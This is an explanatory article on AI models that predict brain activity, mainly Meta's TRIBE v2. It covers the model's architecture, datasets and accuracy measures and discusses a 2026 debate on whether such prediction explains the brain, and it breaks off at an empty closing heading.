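# Do AI models that predict brain activity explain the brain? The debate after TRIBE v2

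## The debate of November 2026 and the terms it uses

On 11 November 2026, *The Journal of Neuroscience* published a debate between two neuroscientists, Bing Wen Brunton and Patrick Mineault, about AI models that predict brain activity. These models take in a film, a sound or speech and estimate how a brain will respond. TRIBE v2, which the technology company Meta released in March 2026, predicts responses in human brain scans. Other models predict the activity of single brain cells in mice. The predictions have become good enough that neuroscientists now disagree about what this success means.

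The article belongs to the journal's Dual Perspectives series, in which two researchers write about the same topic from different perspectives. Natalia Mesa, reporting the same day in The Transmitter's *Future of AI brain models sparks debate* (2026), described a disagreement over whether models that predict brain activity will also help explain how the brain works, and whether explaining the brain also requires a model of the body. An answer to one question doesn't settle the other. A neuroscientist could hold that prediction leads to explanation only in a model that has a body to move, or could doubt the value of prediction and also see no need for a body.

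Brunton and Mineault planned to continue the debate in person on Sunday, 15 November, in Washington, D.C., at the annual meeting of the Society for Neuroscience. The society's *Featured Panel Sessions* lists a ninety-minute session titled "Converging on Understanding? Scale, Embodiment, and the Future of NeuroAI", moderated by Joseph Monaco of the US National Institute of Neurological Disorders and Stroke. NeuroAI is the field where neuroscience and AI research overlap. "Scale" refers to the size of datasets and networks. "Embodiment" is the claim that the body and its interaction with the world shape what the brain does. The idea is old, but according to The Transmitter's *Breaking the jar*, neuroscientists often neglect it when they study the "higher" cognitive functions. According to the program, Brunton argues that brains evolved to control bodies and that studying them without bodies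 limits what anyone can learn. Mineault sees in the new models the beginnings of a shared stock of data in which prediction makes insight into mechanisms possible.

### The debaters and the money

Brunton works in the biology department of the University of Washington and contributed to *NeuroAI and Beyond* (2026), the report of a workshop that the US National Science Foundation convened in August 2025. Participants discussed what AI could still take from neuroscience. They put the inability to interact with the physical world first among the gaps in current AI. One remedy they drew from biology is to design a body and its controller together. Brunton's side of the debate therefore has supporters among people who build AI systems as well as among biologists.

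Mineault has a degree in mathematics and physics and a doctorate in neuroscience from McGill University, according to the Foresight Institute's profile, *Patrick Mineault*. Mineault has worked on software and data science at Google, brain-computer interfaces at Meta, and machine learning at Mila, an AI institute in Montreal, and co-founded Neuromatch, which teaches computational neuroscience internationally. In 2024, while at the Amaranth Foundation, Mineault proposed human beings as a model for safer AI in *NeuroAI for AI Safety*, written with Zanichelli and other colleagues. One co-author was Andreas Tolias of Stanford University, whose team builds predictive models of the mouse brain, so Mineault has close ties to the people whose work is under discussion. Mineault also criticizes such models, and the day after the debate came out published a list of four gaps between artificial vision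 networks and the part of the brain that handles sight, in *Platonic Representations in visual cortex* (2026).

Mesa reported that several teams are betting tens of millions of dollars on applying the approach that produced large language models to the brain. They train artificial neural networks on vast amounts of brain data and expect the models to keep improving. In 2026, Meta, Stanford, the brain-implant company Neuralink and others released or began building such models of human or mouse brains. Nine days before the debate appeared, The Transmitter's *Stanford initiative aims to build digital twin of human* (2026) described a plan to train a model on data that scientists will collect over the next five years. Private donors are paying for the project, according to Stanford's Wu Tsai Neurosciences Institute.

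A digital twin is a model meant to stand in for a brain in experiments, and Meta used the term for TRIBE v2. Meta's *Introducing TRIBE v2* (2026) presented the model as a way for researchers to test theories without human subjects. Scanner time is expensive and volunteers get tired, so a reliable stand-in would be useful even if nobody understood why its predictions were right. Whether it would also explain how a brain works is a separate question, and the answer affects how much of the field's money should go into larger datasets and networks.

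### What the models predict

TRIBE v2 predicts the output of functional magnetic resonance imaging, or fMRI. An fMRI scanner measures a change in the blood that follows neural activity. It cannot detect the electrical pulses, each about a thousandth of a second long, that neurons use to communicate. When neurons in a patch of tissue become more active, nearby blood vessels widen and deliver more oxygen than the tissue uses. Hemoglobin, the molecule that carries oxygen, has different magnetic properties with and without its oxygen, and the scanner registers the change. Neuroscientists call this the BOLD signal, for "blood-oxygen-level dependent". It peaks about five seconds after the neurons become active and takes several more seconds to die away.

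At an ordinary speaking pace of two or three words a second, a listener hears around a dozen more before the signal from the first word peaks. The responses to all those words overlap in the measurement, and any model of fMRI has to separate them.

The signal is also coarse in space. A scanner divides the brain into small cubes called voxels, typically two or three millimeters on a side, and records one number per voxel every second or two. A voxel of gray matter contains hundreds of thousands of neurons. If half of them respond to faces and the other half to voices, the scan shows a voxel that responds to both, just as it would if every neuron responded to both. But fMRI can cover the whole brain of a healthy person, without surgery, while that person watches a film or listens to a story.

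Some projects try to make up for fMRI's slowness by adding another instrument. The Wu Tsai Neurosciences Institute's *Stanford Digital Brain Project* (2026) describes first experiments in which participants watch and listen to natural scenes, make memory judgments and describe what they experienced. The team records their brain activity in turn with fMRI at 7 tesla, a stronger magnetic field than most hospital scanners have, and with magnetoencephalography (MEG). MEG detects the faint magnetic fields that neural currents produce outside the head. It follows activity from one millisecond to the next but locates it much less precisely than fMRI does.

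Recordings of single neurons are a different kind of data. In calcium imaging, a common method in mice, researchers give neurons a protein that glows more brightly when calcium flows into the cell, which happens when the cell fires. A microscope over an opening in the skull then shows which cells are active. Fine electrodes can pick up the cells' electrical pulses directly. Both methods cover a small part of the brain at a time and need surgery, so most of this work uses animals.

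The best-known dataset of this sort comes from MICrONS, a consortium that maps the mouse visual cortex. According to an essay in The Transmitter, Eric Wang and colleagues in the consortium published a model in April 2025 that had learned from recordings of about 135,000 neurons. That is a very large number for the method, but a typical voxel in a human scan contains more neurons. The essay compares the mouse model with TRIBE v2, which was trained on more than 1,000 hours of fMRI. People call both "a model of the brain," but a mouse model that predicts the activity of individual cells could be right or wrong about which cells within a cubic millimeter do what, while an fMRI model makes no predictions at that scale. An fMRI model does cover language, which can't be studied in mice.

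### Encoding models and held-out data

All of these are encoding models. An encoding model takes a stimulus and predicts the brain's response to it. (A decoding model runs the other way, from brain activity to a guess about what the person saw or heard.) The classic version has two stages. Researchers first turn the stimulus into a list of numbers, called features, for each moment in time. For a film these might include how loud the soundtrack is, how much movement there is on the screen and whether a face is in view. They then look for a weighted sum of the features that comes as close as possible to the measured response of a given voxel:

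predicted response of voxel *v* at time *t* = Σ *w*(*v*, *k*, *d*) × *x*(*k*, *t* − *d*)

Here *x*(*k*, *t* − *d*) is the value of feature *k* at *d* seconds before time *t*, and *w* is the weight for that feature at that delay in voxel *v*. The sum runs over all the features and over several delays, because the blood takes seconds to respond. Fitting the model means finding the weights that minimize the squared differences between predicted and measured responses, usually with a penalty on large weights to avoid fitting noise. A voxel in a region that responds to faces should have a large weight on the face feature at a delay of around five seconds.

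The model is linear in its features, since it only multiplies them by weights and adds up the results. Anything more complicated has to happen earlier, when the film is turned into features, so much of the history of the field is about where the features come from.

A good fit to the data used for fitting proves very little. Suppose a model has 1,000 features at four delays each, which makes 4,000 weights per voxel. An hour of scanning with one image every two seconds gives 1,800 measurements per voxel. With more weights than measurements, a model without a penalty can normally reproduce all 1,800 measurements exactly, including the part that came from the volunteer's breathing or scanner noise, even if its features have nothing to do with the brain.

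Researchers therefore adjust the model's weights using one part of the data, the training data, and set aside another part, the held-out data. Then they compare the model's predictions with the held-out measurements. They usually summarize the result with the encoding score, the correlation between predicted and measured responses on the held-out data.

Because the BOLD signal is slow and a film is continuous, neighboring seconds of a recording look much alike. If researchers held out seconds at random, the test would largely repeat the training data, so they hold out whole films, stories or scanning sessions. What they hold out also determines what the test measures. Weiler's *Building AI simulations of the human brain* describes a model that Stanford researchers trained on the brain activity of mice watching action movies. The relevant test was whether it could predict the neurons' responses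 to entirely new visual input. A model can pass that test for one set of mice and still fail to predict the responses of another mouse. Holding out individuals, or whole kinds of task, makes the test harder. A zero-shot prediction is one that a model makes, with no further training, for people, stimuli or tasks absent from its training data. Meta claims that TRIBE v2 can do this for new people, languages and tasks.

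### From borrowed features to foundation models

Encoding models are older than the AI networks that now supply their features. In 2008 Kendrick Kay and colleagues described photographs using simple filters for edges of different sizes and orientations, and with those features they could identify from an fMRI scan which photograph a person was looking at. The shift to AI networks came in 2014, with two papers that Mineault cites as early evidence that artificial networks can account for activity deep in the visual cortex. Daniel Yamins and colleagues used the internal activity of a deep neural network as the features for predicting the responses of neurons in monkeys. Seyed-Mahdi Khaligh-Razavi and Nikolaus Kriegeskorte compared many models with brain recordings by checking which images each represented as similar, and a deep network matched the recordings best. The match was surprising because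 the networks had learned to recognize objects from labeled photographs, without any brain data. From about 2018 researchers did the same for language. Shailee Jain and Alexander Huth, for instance, used the internal activity of a language network to predict the fMRI responses of people listening to stories. Each improvement in AI supplied new features to try, and Toneva (2026), in *Transforming AI models into useful model organisms*, calls the result a "gold rush". Through 2024 the usual procedure hardly changed. Researchers left the AI network as it was and, for each new person or animal, fitted a new linear map from its features to each voxel or neuron.

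Foundation models of the brain differ at that last step, because a single network learns from many brains at once. The term comes from AI, where a foundation model is a large network trained on broad data and adaptable to many tasks. In *From Prediction to Understanding*, Serre and Pavlick (2025) attribute the success of foundation models to generative pretraining, the "GP" in ChatGPT's name, in which a network learns to predict what comes next in vast amounts of internet text without anyone having to label it. They also asked whether the approach would transform brain science, so the question that Brunton and Mineault took up was at least a year old.

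In neuroscience, "foundation model" has two easily confused uses. A language network such as the one inside ChatGPT is a foundation model of text, and researchers can use its features in an encoding model even though it was not trained on brain recordings. A foundation model of the brain is trained on brain recordings. TRIBE v2 combines the two, using features from networks for video, sound and language and a further network trained on scans of more than 700 volunteers. Meta's previous model was trained on scans of four. In animal research, the Tolias team's model, described in Stanford's *The Enigma Project*, has about a billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a network) and is trained on what an animal sees, how its neurons respond and what it does.

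It isn't obvious that pooling data from different brains should work. With fMRI, researchers can warp each person's scan onto a standard brain, so that a given location means roughly the same thing in everyone. They can't match individual neurons this way, because no cell in one mouse is the counterpart of a particular cell in another. The Transmitter's *Why neural foundation models work* argues that pooling works because groups of neurons show collective patterns of activity, which researchers can recover from quite different samples of cells and which are similar across individuals. A network trained on data from many animals can learn these shared patterns. The patterns are often similar across related tasks too, although neuroscientists cannot know beforehand which tasks will be related in this sense.

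## How TRIBE v2 predicts brain activity from films and speech

A volunteer in a scanner might watch a 100-second clip in which, after 40 seconds, a woman comes through a door on the left of the picture and says, "You missed the train." TRIBE v2 uses the same clip to estimate what the scanner will record each second at about 29,000 places in the brain. *A foundation model of vision, audition, and language for in-silico neuroscience* (d'Ascoli, Rapin and colleagues, 2026) describes the model. Three existing AI networks turn the clip into numbers, and a new network turns those numbers into a predicted scan.

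### From the clip to 1,152 numbers

The existing networks process words, sound and pictures separately. A speech-recognition program first transcribes the dialogue and records when each word begins and ends. Llama-3.2-3B, a language model with about three billion parameters, then processes each word together with the 1,024 words before it. Each layer of the model turns the word into a long list of numbers, called an embedding, which depends on the earlier text as well as the word itself. "Train" therefore gets different embeddings in a story about a railway station and a story about a boxer. TRIBE v2 works in half-second steps (2 Hz), so the software adds up the embeddings of the words spoken during each step.

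The soundtrack goes to Wav2Vec-Bert-2.0, a network that learned patterns in speech from unlabeled recordings. It processes 60 seconds of sound at a time and produces 50 embeddings per second, which the software reduces to two per second. The embeddings can capture sounds that a transcript leaves out, such as the tone of the woman's voice or the slam of the door.

For the pictures, d'Ascoli and colleagues used V-JEPA 2, which Meta trained to predict hidden parts of a video from the visible parts. Every half second, it receives 64 frames from the preceding four seconds. *Feature Visualization Recovers Known Cortical Selectivity from TRIBE v2* (Bladon and Bent, 2026) reports that V-JEPA 2 divides each frame into a grid of 16 × 16 patches and processes the frames in pairs. This produces 32 × 256 = 8,192 embeddings of 1,408 numbers each, or about 11.5 million numbers per layer for every half second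 of film. To keep the data to a manageable size, TRIBE v2 averages all 8,192 embeddings into a single embedding of 1,408 numbers, which no longer records which patch contained an object. (The TRIBE v2 paper gives the embedding length as 1,280, but eugenehp's *TRIBE v2*, a converted copy of the released weights, also lists 1,408.)

All three networks have many layers. Early layers tend to capture simple properties such as edges or pitch, and later layers more abstract ones. To keep some of both, the software sorts the layers into a few groups, averages within each group and places the averages side by side. A linear map, which does learn from brain data, then compresses the result to 384 numbers each for text, sound and video. Joining these end to end turns the clip into a table with 1,152 columns and 200 rows, one for each half second.

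### From 1,152 numbers to a predicted scan

The next component is a transformer, the type of network inside large language models. It processes the 200 rows together. Each of its eight layers adds to every row some information from the other rows:

information added to row *t* = Σ *a*(*t*, *u*) × *m*(*u*)

The sum runs over all rows *u* in the 100-second window. *m*(*u*) is a transformed copy of row *u*, and *a*(*t*, *u*) is a weight that sets how much of it row *t* receives. For each *t*, the weights add up to one. A classic encoding model also takes a weighted sum over time, but its weights stay the same whatever is on the screen. The transformer computes *a*(*t*, *u*) from the contents of the two rows, so a line of dialogue could count for more after a long silence than during a quarrel. Each layer does this eight times in parallel, with different weights each time, and then applies a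 small nonlinear network to every row. Before the first layer, the model adds learned markers to the rows to identify each row's place in the window and the person whose scan it is predicting.

To find out what the transformer contributes, d'Ascoli and colleagues also built a linear version of the model. It uses the same features but replaces the transformer with a fixed weighted sum over nine seconds.

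After the transformer, the software averages neighboring rows so that one row remains per second. The last step is linear and differs from person to person:

predicted response of person *s* at location *v* and time *t* = Σ *W*(*s*, *v*, *k*) × *z*(*k*, *t*) + *b*(*s*, *v*)

Here *z*(*k*, *t*) is the *k*-th of the 1,152 numbers that the transformer outputs for second *t*, *W* is person *s*'s weight for that number at location *v*, and *b* is a constant. The prediction is a weighted sum, as in the classic encoding model, but the features are learned instead of hand-picked. Delays are unnecessary because the transformer has already combined information across time.

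For the cortex, the folded outer sheet of the brain, the locations are 20,484 points on a standard surface. The measured value at each point comes from a ball of tissue with a radius of three millimeters. One person's layer therefore has 1,152 × 20,484 weights, or about 23.6 million, and the layers for all 25 people in the training data have about 590 million. The transformer has perhaps 127 million, by the usual rule of thumb of twelve times the squared width per layer. Most of the weights trained on brain data are therefore used to map a shared description of the clip onto the layout of one particular brain.

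The version that Meta released differs slightly from the one in the paper. According to docs.rs' *tribev2 0.0.4*, the documentation of an independent port of the model, an extra layer expands the 1,152 numbers to 2,048 before the final layer, which has about 42 million weights. The released version also includes the final layer for only one subject, an artificial "average" one.

TRIBE v2 also predicts 8,802 voxels below the cortex, in eight structures that include the hippocampus and the amygdala. The layer that predicts these voxels has about 10.1 million weights per person. *TRIBE v2*, the Hugging Face page where Meta distributes the model, lists separate training runs for the cortex and these deeper structures. One of the eight is the lateral ventricles, fluid-filled cavities that contain no neurons. If the model predicts the signal there, that signal must come from something other than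 neurons in the ventricles, such as blood vessels, head movement or blur from neighboring tissue.

### How the model learns

Before training, the researchers rescaled the signal at each location to have a mean of zero and a standard deviation of one over each scanning session. The model therefore predicts rises and falls relative to a location's average, not the signal's absolute strength. Training minimizes the squared error, as in a classic encoding model, but for everyone in the training data at once.

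Most of the computation goes into running the borrowed networks. Extracting their features took 24 hours on 128 graphics processors, while training the rest of the model on the stored features took less than a day on one processor of the same kind.

The blood signal lags behind the neurons, so the researchers matched each moment of the scan with the clip five seconds earlier. When the woman speaks at second 40, her words line up with the scan at second 45. The offset is the same for every person and every part of the brain, but the transformer can correct it by drawing on neighboring rows, so the predicted delay sometimes differs from five seconds. Strawa (2026), in *An In-Silico Audit of Topographic Organization in a Multimodal Brain-Response Model*, played pure tones to the released model and found that the predicted responses peaked two to three seconds later than the offset assumes.

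Many stimuli lack one or two of the three inputs. A podcast has no picture, and a silent film has neither words nor sound. To prepare the model for this, the researchers used modality dropout: during training they replaced each input with zeros with a probability of 0.3, and drew again if all three were zeroed. When a clip has all three inputs, the model therefore receives all of them about 35 percent of the time, two about 45 percent of the time, and one about 19 percent of the time. A user can then run the model on speech alone by setting the video features to zero. *RABBiT* (2026), which presents a rival model for speech, did this with recorded stories and noted that although TRIBE v2 has been trained with missing inputs, its training still aims at the case where all three are present.

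### Predicting people the model has never seen

A layer with 23.6 million weights fitted to one volunteer is no use for predicting a new person's brain activity, so the researchers added another layer for an "unseen subject". During training, the model uses this layer instead of the volunteer's own with a probability of 0.1. The added layer is therefore trained on examples from all 25 volunteers and has to work for all of them.

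The unseen-subject layer learns to predict an average response because it is trained to minimize squared error. Suppose a scene raises the signal at some location by 1 in half of the people and by 3 in the other half. A model with no information about whose scan it is predicting minimizes squared error by predicting 2, even though nobody's signal rises by 2. Predicting the average allows zero-shot prediction for a new group of people, but it also means that, without further training, TRIBE v2 is a "digital twin" only of the average of its training volunteers.

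To model a new person, the researchers fine-tune the network with a single pass through half of that person's recordings, which come to at most an hour. They adjust both the transformer and the final layer. The new person's layer starts from the unseen-subject layer, so the model begins with the average and learns how the individual differs from it.

Full layers would be too large for this, because those for the 321 participants in the largest test study would have about 7.6 billion weights. The researchers therefore split the unseen-subject layer into two smaller ones with a bottleneck of 128 numbers between them. All participants share the first layer, and each gets a separate copy of the second, which has about 2.6 million weights (128 × 20,484). The bottleneck reduces the number of weights by a factor of nine, but the model's predictions for different people can then differ only in how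 they combine the same 128 signals.

### The 720 volunteers

The researchers trained TRIBE v2 on about 452 hours of fMRI from 25 people and tested it on about 666 hours from 695 others. The paper's abstract combines these into a dataset of over 1,000 hours from 720 people. The number comparable to the four people whose scans trained the previous model is 25, though Meta's announcement used 720. Brain Encoding Response Generator's *fmri-dascoli_2026-tribe_v2*, the model's page in a software library for researchers, gives the correct training data in one paragraph but a few lines later describes the model as trained on all 720.

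| Dataset | Use | People | Hours of fMRI | What the volunteers watched or heard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Courtois NeuroMod | training | 4 | 269 | six seasons of *Friends* and four movies |
| Lebel2023 | training | 8 | 86 | stories from the podcast *The Moth* |
| BoldMoments | training | 10 | 62 | 1,102 video clips, three seconds each |
| Wen2017 | training | 3 | 35 | short clips without sound |
| Le Petit Prince | testing | 112 | 180 | readings of the book in several languages |
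| Human Connectome Project | testing | 176 | 179 | about an hour of film, in a 7-tesla scanner |
| Naturalistic Neuroimaging Database | testing | 86 | 161 | one of ten full-length movies |
| Narratives | testing | 321 | 147 | spoken stories |

(The paper's description of the Human Connectome Project data gives 167 people, where its own table has 176.)

The training studies in the table are "deep", with an average of 18 hours of scanning per person and 67 hours for each of the four *Friends* viewers. The test studies are "broad", with an average of less than an hour per person. d'Ascoli and colleagues divided them this way because earlier work had found that models learn better from a lot of data on a few people, and because a reliable group response requires many people. The model did not learn from any of the 695 people except in the fine-tuning experiments.

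I think this division is sensible. Every test person is new to the model, which makes the test harder than you would expect from the headline. But four people supplied about 60 percent of the training hours, so unless the training procedure corrects for that, the "average" subject is skewed toward them.

None of the training volunteers looked at still pictures, and the team that compiled BoldMoments deliberately chose clips with movement. *Boosting Brain-to-Image Decoding with TRIBE v2 Data Augmentation* (2026) needed predicted responses to photographs, so it turned each photograph into a frozen three-second video and noted that this took the model well outside its training data. The eight studies also included no one who simply read. When a user supplies a written text, the software converts it to speech and then transcribes the speech to get the timing of the words, so the prediction is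 for a person who hears the text.

### What changed from TRIBE v1

The earlier model, *TRIBE* (d'Ascoli, Rapin and colleagues, 2025), won the Algonauts 2025 competition, in which 263 teams tried to predict four people's brain responses to films. It used the same three feature networks, the same averaging over image patches and the same number of transformer layers as TRIBE v2. Most of the changes in version 2 are to the data and the output.

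TRIBE v1 was trained on data from four people watching films and television with sound. Version 2 added data from people who listened to podcasts or watched short clips or silent video. TRIBE v1 predicted the average activity in each of 1,000 parcels of cortex, each containing many voxels, whereas v2 predicts activity at 29,286 separate locations, 29 times as many. Meta advertised a "70x resolution increase" over "similar models" but did not name them. TRIBE v1 also had no layer for unseen subjects, and the researchers did not test it on new people.

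Each layer of TRIBE v2's transformer has only about a seventh as many weights as a layer in TRIBE v1, whose transformer was 3,072 numbers wide. The new transformer is narrower, and the number of weights in a layer grows with the square of its width. A bigger transformer therefore can't explain TRIBE v2's gains in coverage. For the competition, the team also combined the predictions of 1,000 separately trained v1 models.

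The researchers had evidence from TRIBE v1 for the parts they kept. The model's encoding score fell by about a quarter when they removed the transformer, and by about six percent when they trained a separate model for each of the four people.

The scores of the two versions are hard to compare because the researchers removed slow drift in the scanner signal before training version 2, while the competition's data still contained it. Scanner signals drift over a session for reasons unrelated to the stimulus. With its long window, the model could use this drift to raise its score in brain areas that it otherwise predicted badly. Removing the drift lowered the scores considerably, but a score without drift is better evidence that the model has learned something about the brain's response to the film.

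### Design choices that bear on explanation

Some of the decisions that made TRIBE v2 practical limit what its success can show about how the brain works. The most basic was to use feature networks that had not been trained on brain data. Llama learned to predict text, Wav2Vec-Bert to fill in gaps in recorded sound, and V-JEPA 2 to fill in gaps in video. The researchers kept all three frozen, so training on brain recordings could not change them. If V-JEPA 2 recognizes a face differently from the brain, that training cannot correct the difference and can only teach the later layers to use V-JEPA 2's output.

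Freezing is well justified because a network of billions of parameters, if trained further on 25 people's scans, could easily lose general knowledge and learn chance patterns in the training set. D'Ascoli and colleagues credit the frozen features with making the model robust to unfamiliar material. *RABBiT* instead used brain-tuning, which is further training of a pretrained network on brain recordings.

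The transcript raises a related difficulty because it gives TRIBE v2 words that another program has already separated, spelled correctly, and marked with start and end times. A listener's brain has to find those words in a continuous stream of sound. The sound features may contain some of the same information, but the model doesn't have to rely on them.

In the early visual cortex, neighboring areas of tissue respond to neighboring parts of the visual field, and anything to the left of the point of gaze activates the right half of the brain. If the volunteer keeps looking at the center of the screen, the woman at the door, who is on the left, first activates the right side. If the clip is mirrored, the response moves to the left side. d'Ascoli and colleagues expected averaging over image patches to hurt predictions in these areas, though a network could in principle mark each patch's embedding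 with its location in a way that survives averaging.

Strawa tested this by showing the released model flickering checkerboards on one half of the screen at a time. The model predicted almost no difference between the two sides of the brain (an effect size of 0.05). The same analysis gave 2.73 for a stand-in model into which Strawa had built a map of the visual field. The released model did better with motion, which can survive averaging over positions. Moving dots produced the strongest predicted responses in the area known to respond to motion. Losing information about position may be tolerable for predicting responses to films, because viewers move their eyes constantly and an object's place on the screen is a poor guide to where its image falls on the retina, but it is a serious defect for experiments in which people stare at a fixed point.

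Strawa also looked for the map of pitch in the auditory cortex, where neighboring areas respond most to similar tones, and didn't find it. Averaging over image patches can't explain this, because the sound features don't go through a comparable step. Strawa suggests the cause may be the training audio, which is mostly speech and film soundtracks. A better video pipeline therefore might not restore everything that is missing.

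The last compromise is that the model can use information from later in the clip. Wav2Vec-Bert processes a whole 60-second chunk at once, so each embedding can draw on both earlier and later sound. The sound features for second 39 may therefore contain traces of the sentence the woman speaks at second 40, which a listener might anticipate but cannot yet have heard. d'Ascoli and colleagues point this out, and describe the text and video features as limited to the past. But even the text features run slightly ahead, because a word's embedding enters at the half second in which the word begins, before the speaker has finished it. The transformer that follows is also of a type that lets every row draw on later rows.

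The model's access to upcoming words need not make its predictions of the slow fMRI signal less accurate, but it matters a great deal to anyone using the model to study how the brain anticipates what comes next. Neuroscientists who study language have long asked whether the brain predicts upcoming words or only reacts to them. A model with access to those words could match the scans in either case.

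## What the accuracy scores measure

To test TRIBE v2, researchers compare two curves for each place in the brain: the response that the model predicted over time and the response that the scanner recorded. The encoding score is the Pearson correlation between them:

*r* = Σ (*p*(*t*) − *p̄*)(*m*(*t*) − *m̄*) / √[ Σ (*p*(*t*) − *p̄*)² × Σ (*m*(*t*) − *m̄*)² ]

Here *p*(*t*) and *m*(*t*) are the predicted and measured responses at time *t*, and *p̄* and *m̄* are their averages over the recording. The score is 1 if the curves always rise and fall in proportion, 0 if they have no linear relation, and −1 if one always falls in proportion as the other rises. The score depends only on the shape of the curves, so a model that predicted every change at a tenth of its true size would still score 1. The square of the score is the share of the variance in the measurements that the predictions can account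 for after the best rescaling. A score of 0.5 therefore corresponds to 25 percent of the variance, and a score of 0.2 to 4 percent.

d'Ascoli and colleagues calculate *r* for each person and region over all the held-out recordings and then take the average, which hides large differences. TRIBE v2 scores two to three times lower below the cortex than in it. Within the cortex, its scores peak in the temporal lobe for podcasts and in the visual areas for silent video.

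The model also predicts most of the cortex better than chance when people watch films with sound, but even weak predictions can pass that test. For the significance test, the researchers kept one reading per minute, because readings closer together are not independent. At that rate, a tenth of one *Friends* viewer's recordings would leave about 400 readings. With 400 readings, a correlation of 0.1 is statistically significant, although it accounts for only 1 percent of the variance.

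### A winning score of 0.21

TRIBE v1 won the Algonauts 2025 contest against 262 other teams with a score of 0.2146, and the runner-up scored 0.2096. In a table caption, d'Ascoli and colleagues credit TRIBE v2 with the win, but they had already reported the same scores for v1.

TRIBE v1 won by 0.005, slightly more than the gap between second and fifth place. Its scores varied much more than that across the four viewers, from 0.17 to 0.24. The third-placed team did better for the viewer on whom TRIBE v1 scored lowest. The contest showed that TRIBE v1 was at least as good as its best competitors, but four people are too few to show that it would keep its lead with other viewers.

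The choice of film affected the score even more. D'Ascoli and colleagues report a score of 0.32 on an unseen season of *Friends* for a model trained on the previous six. The score fell to 0.26 for *Pulp Fiction*, 0.19 for a wildlife documentary and 0.17 for a silent Charlie Chaplin film. A score is therefore hard to interpret without knowing how closely the test resembled the training data.

### The noise ceiling

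A score of 0.21 corresponds to less than 5 percent of the variance, but no model could reach 100 percent, because the scanner adds noise, volunteers move and breathe, and their minds wander. The noise ceiling is the highest score a model could get with this noise, even if it predicted the response to the film perfectly.

To estimate the ceiling, researchers can show someone the same film twice and treat whatever differs between the two recordings as noise. The four viewers in the contest data had seen *Hidden Figures* and the documentary *Life* twice. If ρ is the correlation between the two viewings at some place in the brain, the formula that the TRIBE v1 team used comes to:

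ceiling = √[ 2ρ / (1 + ρ) ]

The fraction 2ρ / (1 + ρ) is the repeatable share of the variance in the average of two viewings, and the square root turns it into a correlation. If the viewings correlate at 0.2, the ceiling is 0.58. (For a single viewing it would be √ρ, or 0.45.)

Dividing the model's score by the ceiling gives a normalized score. For TRIBE v1 it averaged 0.54, and it came close to 1 in the regions that process sound and language. d'Ascoli and colleagues write that the model captures 54 percent of the explainable variance, but 0.54 is a ratio of correlations, and the share of variance is its square, about 29 percent. By this estimate, TRIBE v1 missed around 70 percent of what a perfect model could have predicted. More training data may reduce that gap, since scores were still rising as data was added.

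The estimate also depends on what counts as noise. Someone watching a film for the second time may respond differently because they know how it ends. The calculation treats this difference as noise, although it is a real response to the film.

### Why a model can match the group better than a person does

For TRIBE v2, the researchers compared the model with human volunteers instead of a noise ceiling. They correlated its zero-shot predictions for an unseen study with the group response, the average over everyone who had watched or heard the same thing. They also correlated each volunteer's scan with the average of the other volunteers' scans.

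In all four test datasets, TRIBE v2 matched the group better than most of the volunteers did. The gap was widest in the Human Connectome Project data, where the model's correlation was near 0.4, about twice the median volunteer's. Most of this advantage could come from averaging, so it doesn't necessarily mean that the model captures more about how people respond to a film than a human brain can show.

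An example with invented numbers shows how. Suppose that at one place in the brain, everyone's response is the sum of a signal that all viewers share, with a variance of 1, and an individual part with a variance of 24. One person's recording then has a total variance of 25. Averaging the recordings of 175 other people leaves the shared signal intact but shrinks the variance of the individual parts to 24/175, or about 0.14. The correlations with the group are:

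one person: 1 / √(25 × 1.14) ≈ 0.19

a perfect model of the shared signal: 1 / √1.14 ≈ 0.94

A model that scores 0.4 would reach 0.4/0.94, or about 43 percent, of the best possible correlation. Squaring that gives roughly 18 percent of the explainable variance, which is the variance in the signal the viewers shared. The model would score twice as high as a typical volunteer while missing more than four fifths of this variance. It would need to capture only 4 percent to match the volunteer's score. The volunteer scores low because a single recording contains a lot of individual variation, which the model's prediction does not.

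The numbers in this example are illustrative. The variance of 24 puts a typical person close to the observed correlation of about 0.2. The example also assumes that the shared signal has the same strength and timing in everyone, and that the individual parts are unrelated to the shared signal and to each other. It treats 0.4 as the score at a single place, whereas the real figure is an average over the brain. Real data will break some of these assumptions. A frightening scene may change everybody's breathing at once, which would add a blood-flow effect to the shared signal. The individual part also isn't all noise, because it includes whatever a scene means to one viewer and not to the others.

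The same arithmetic makes it hard to compare studies of different sizes. With 20 people in the group instead of 175, even a perfect model would reach only 0.67. *RABBiT* makes the related point that agreement between people is not a strict upper limit for a model that predicts their average. Its own speech model reached about 0.55 in the primary auditory cortex, where the agreement between listeners was only 0.27.

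A good prediction of the average is still useful. Most fMRI studies report group results, so a researcher planning such a study might learn more from TRIBE v2 than from a pilot scan of a single volunteer. D'Ascoli and colleagues propose this use.

### The linear baseline

A model's score can also be compared with that of a simpler model. The researchers compared TRIBE v2 with a linear model that uses the same features, which come from Llama, Wav2Vec-Bert and V-JEPA 2. If the linear model had used hand-picked features, TRIBE v2's advantage could have come from either those three models or the transformer that Meta trained. The researchers let the linear model train for up to 30 passes through the data, twice as many as TRIBE v2, because it learned more slowly.

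TRIBE v2 did better than the linear version on every dataset. But the comparison doesn't isolate the benefit of a nonlinear model, because TRIBE v2's transformer can use 100 seconds of the stimulus and the linear version can use only nine.

Meta's largest reported gains come from a different comparison. After fine-tuning on a new person, TRIBE v2 scored two to four times as high as a linear model trained from scratch on that person. But TRIBE v2 had already learned from 452 hours of other people's scans, so the gain combines the effects of the transformer and the extra data. Removing the transformer from TRIBE v1 had lowered its score by only about a quarter, so much of a two- to fourfold gain must come from something other than the transformer. For a laboratory with an hour of scans per volunteer, the whole gain matters regardless of its source.

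Zhao, Kang and colleagues (2026) at the University of Maryland independently examined the value of complex models in *When Model Complexity Matters in Cross-Subject Naturalistic fMRI Prediction*. They trained several networks from scratch and compared them with ridge regression, a linear method that penalizes large weights, giving every model the same features. MIRAGE, a transformer-based network, scored within about 1 percent of the linear model on the Human Connectome Project films but clearly higher on two other datasets.

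The team also checked whether predictions from TRIBE v2's architecture reproduced which brain regions' activity rises and falls together. On the Human Connectome Project films, its predicted pattern correlated with the measured one at 0.56, compared with 0.59 for the linear model. The linear model also scored higher on short silent clips (0.44 to 0.18), while TRIBE v2's architecture scored higher on the contest's television and film data (0.63 to 0.60). On the Human Connectome Project data, the linear model had 11 million weights and TRIBE v2's architecture had 357 million.

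These results do not contradict Meta's, because Zhao and colleagues did not test the released model. They trained each network on one dataset at a time, which puts large networks at a disadvantage, and tested it on new people who mostly watched the same films as the training group. The results still show that a transformer's advantage over a linear model depends on the data and on the kind of accuracy researchers test.

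### Scores that rise for the wrong reasons

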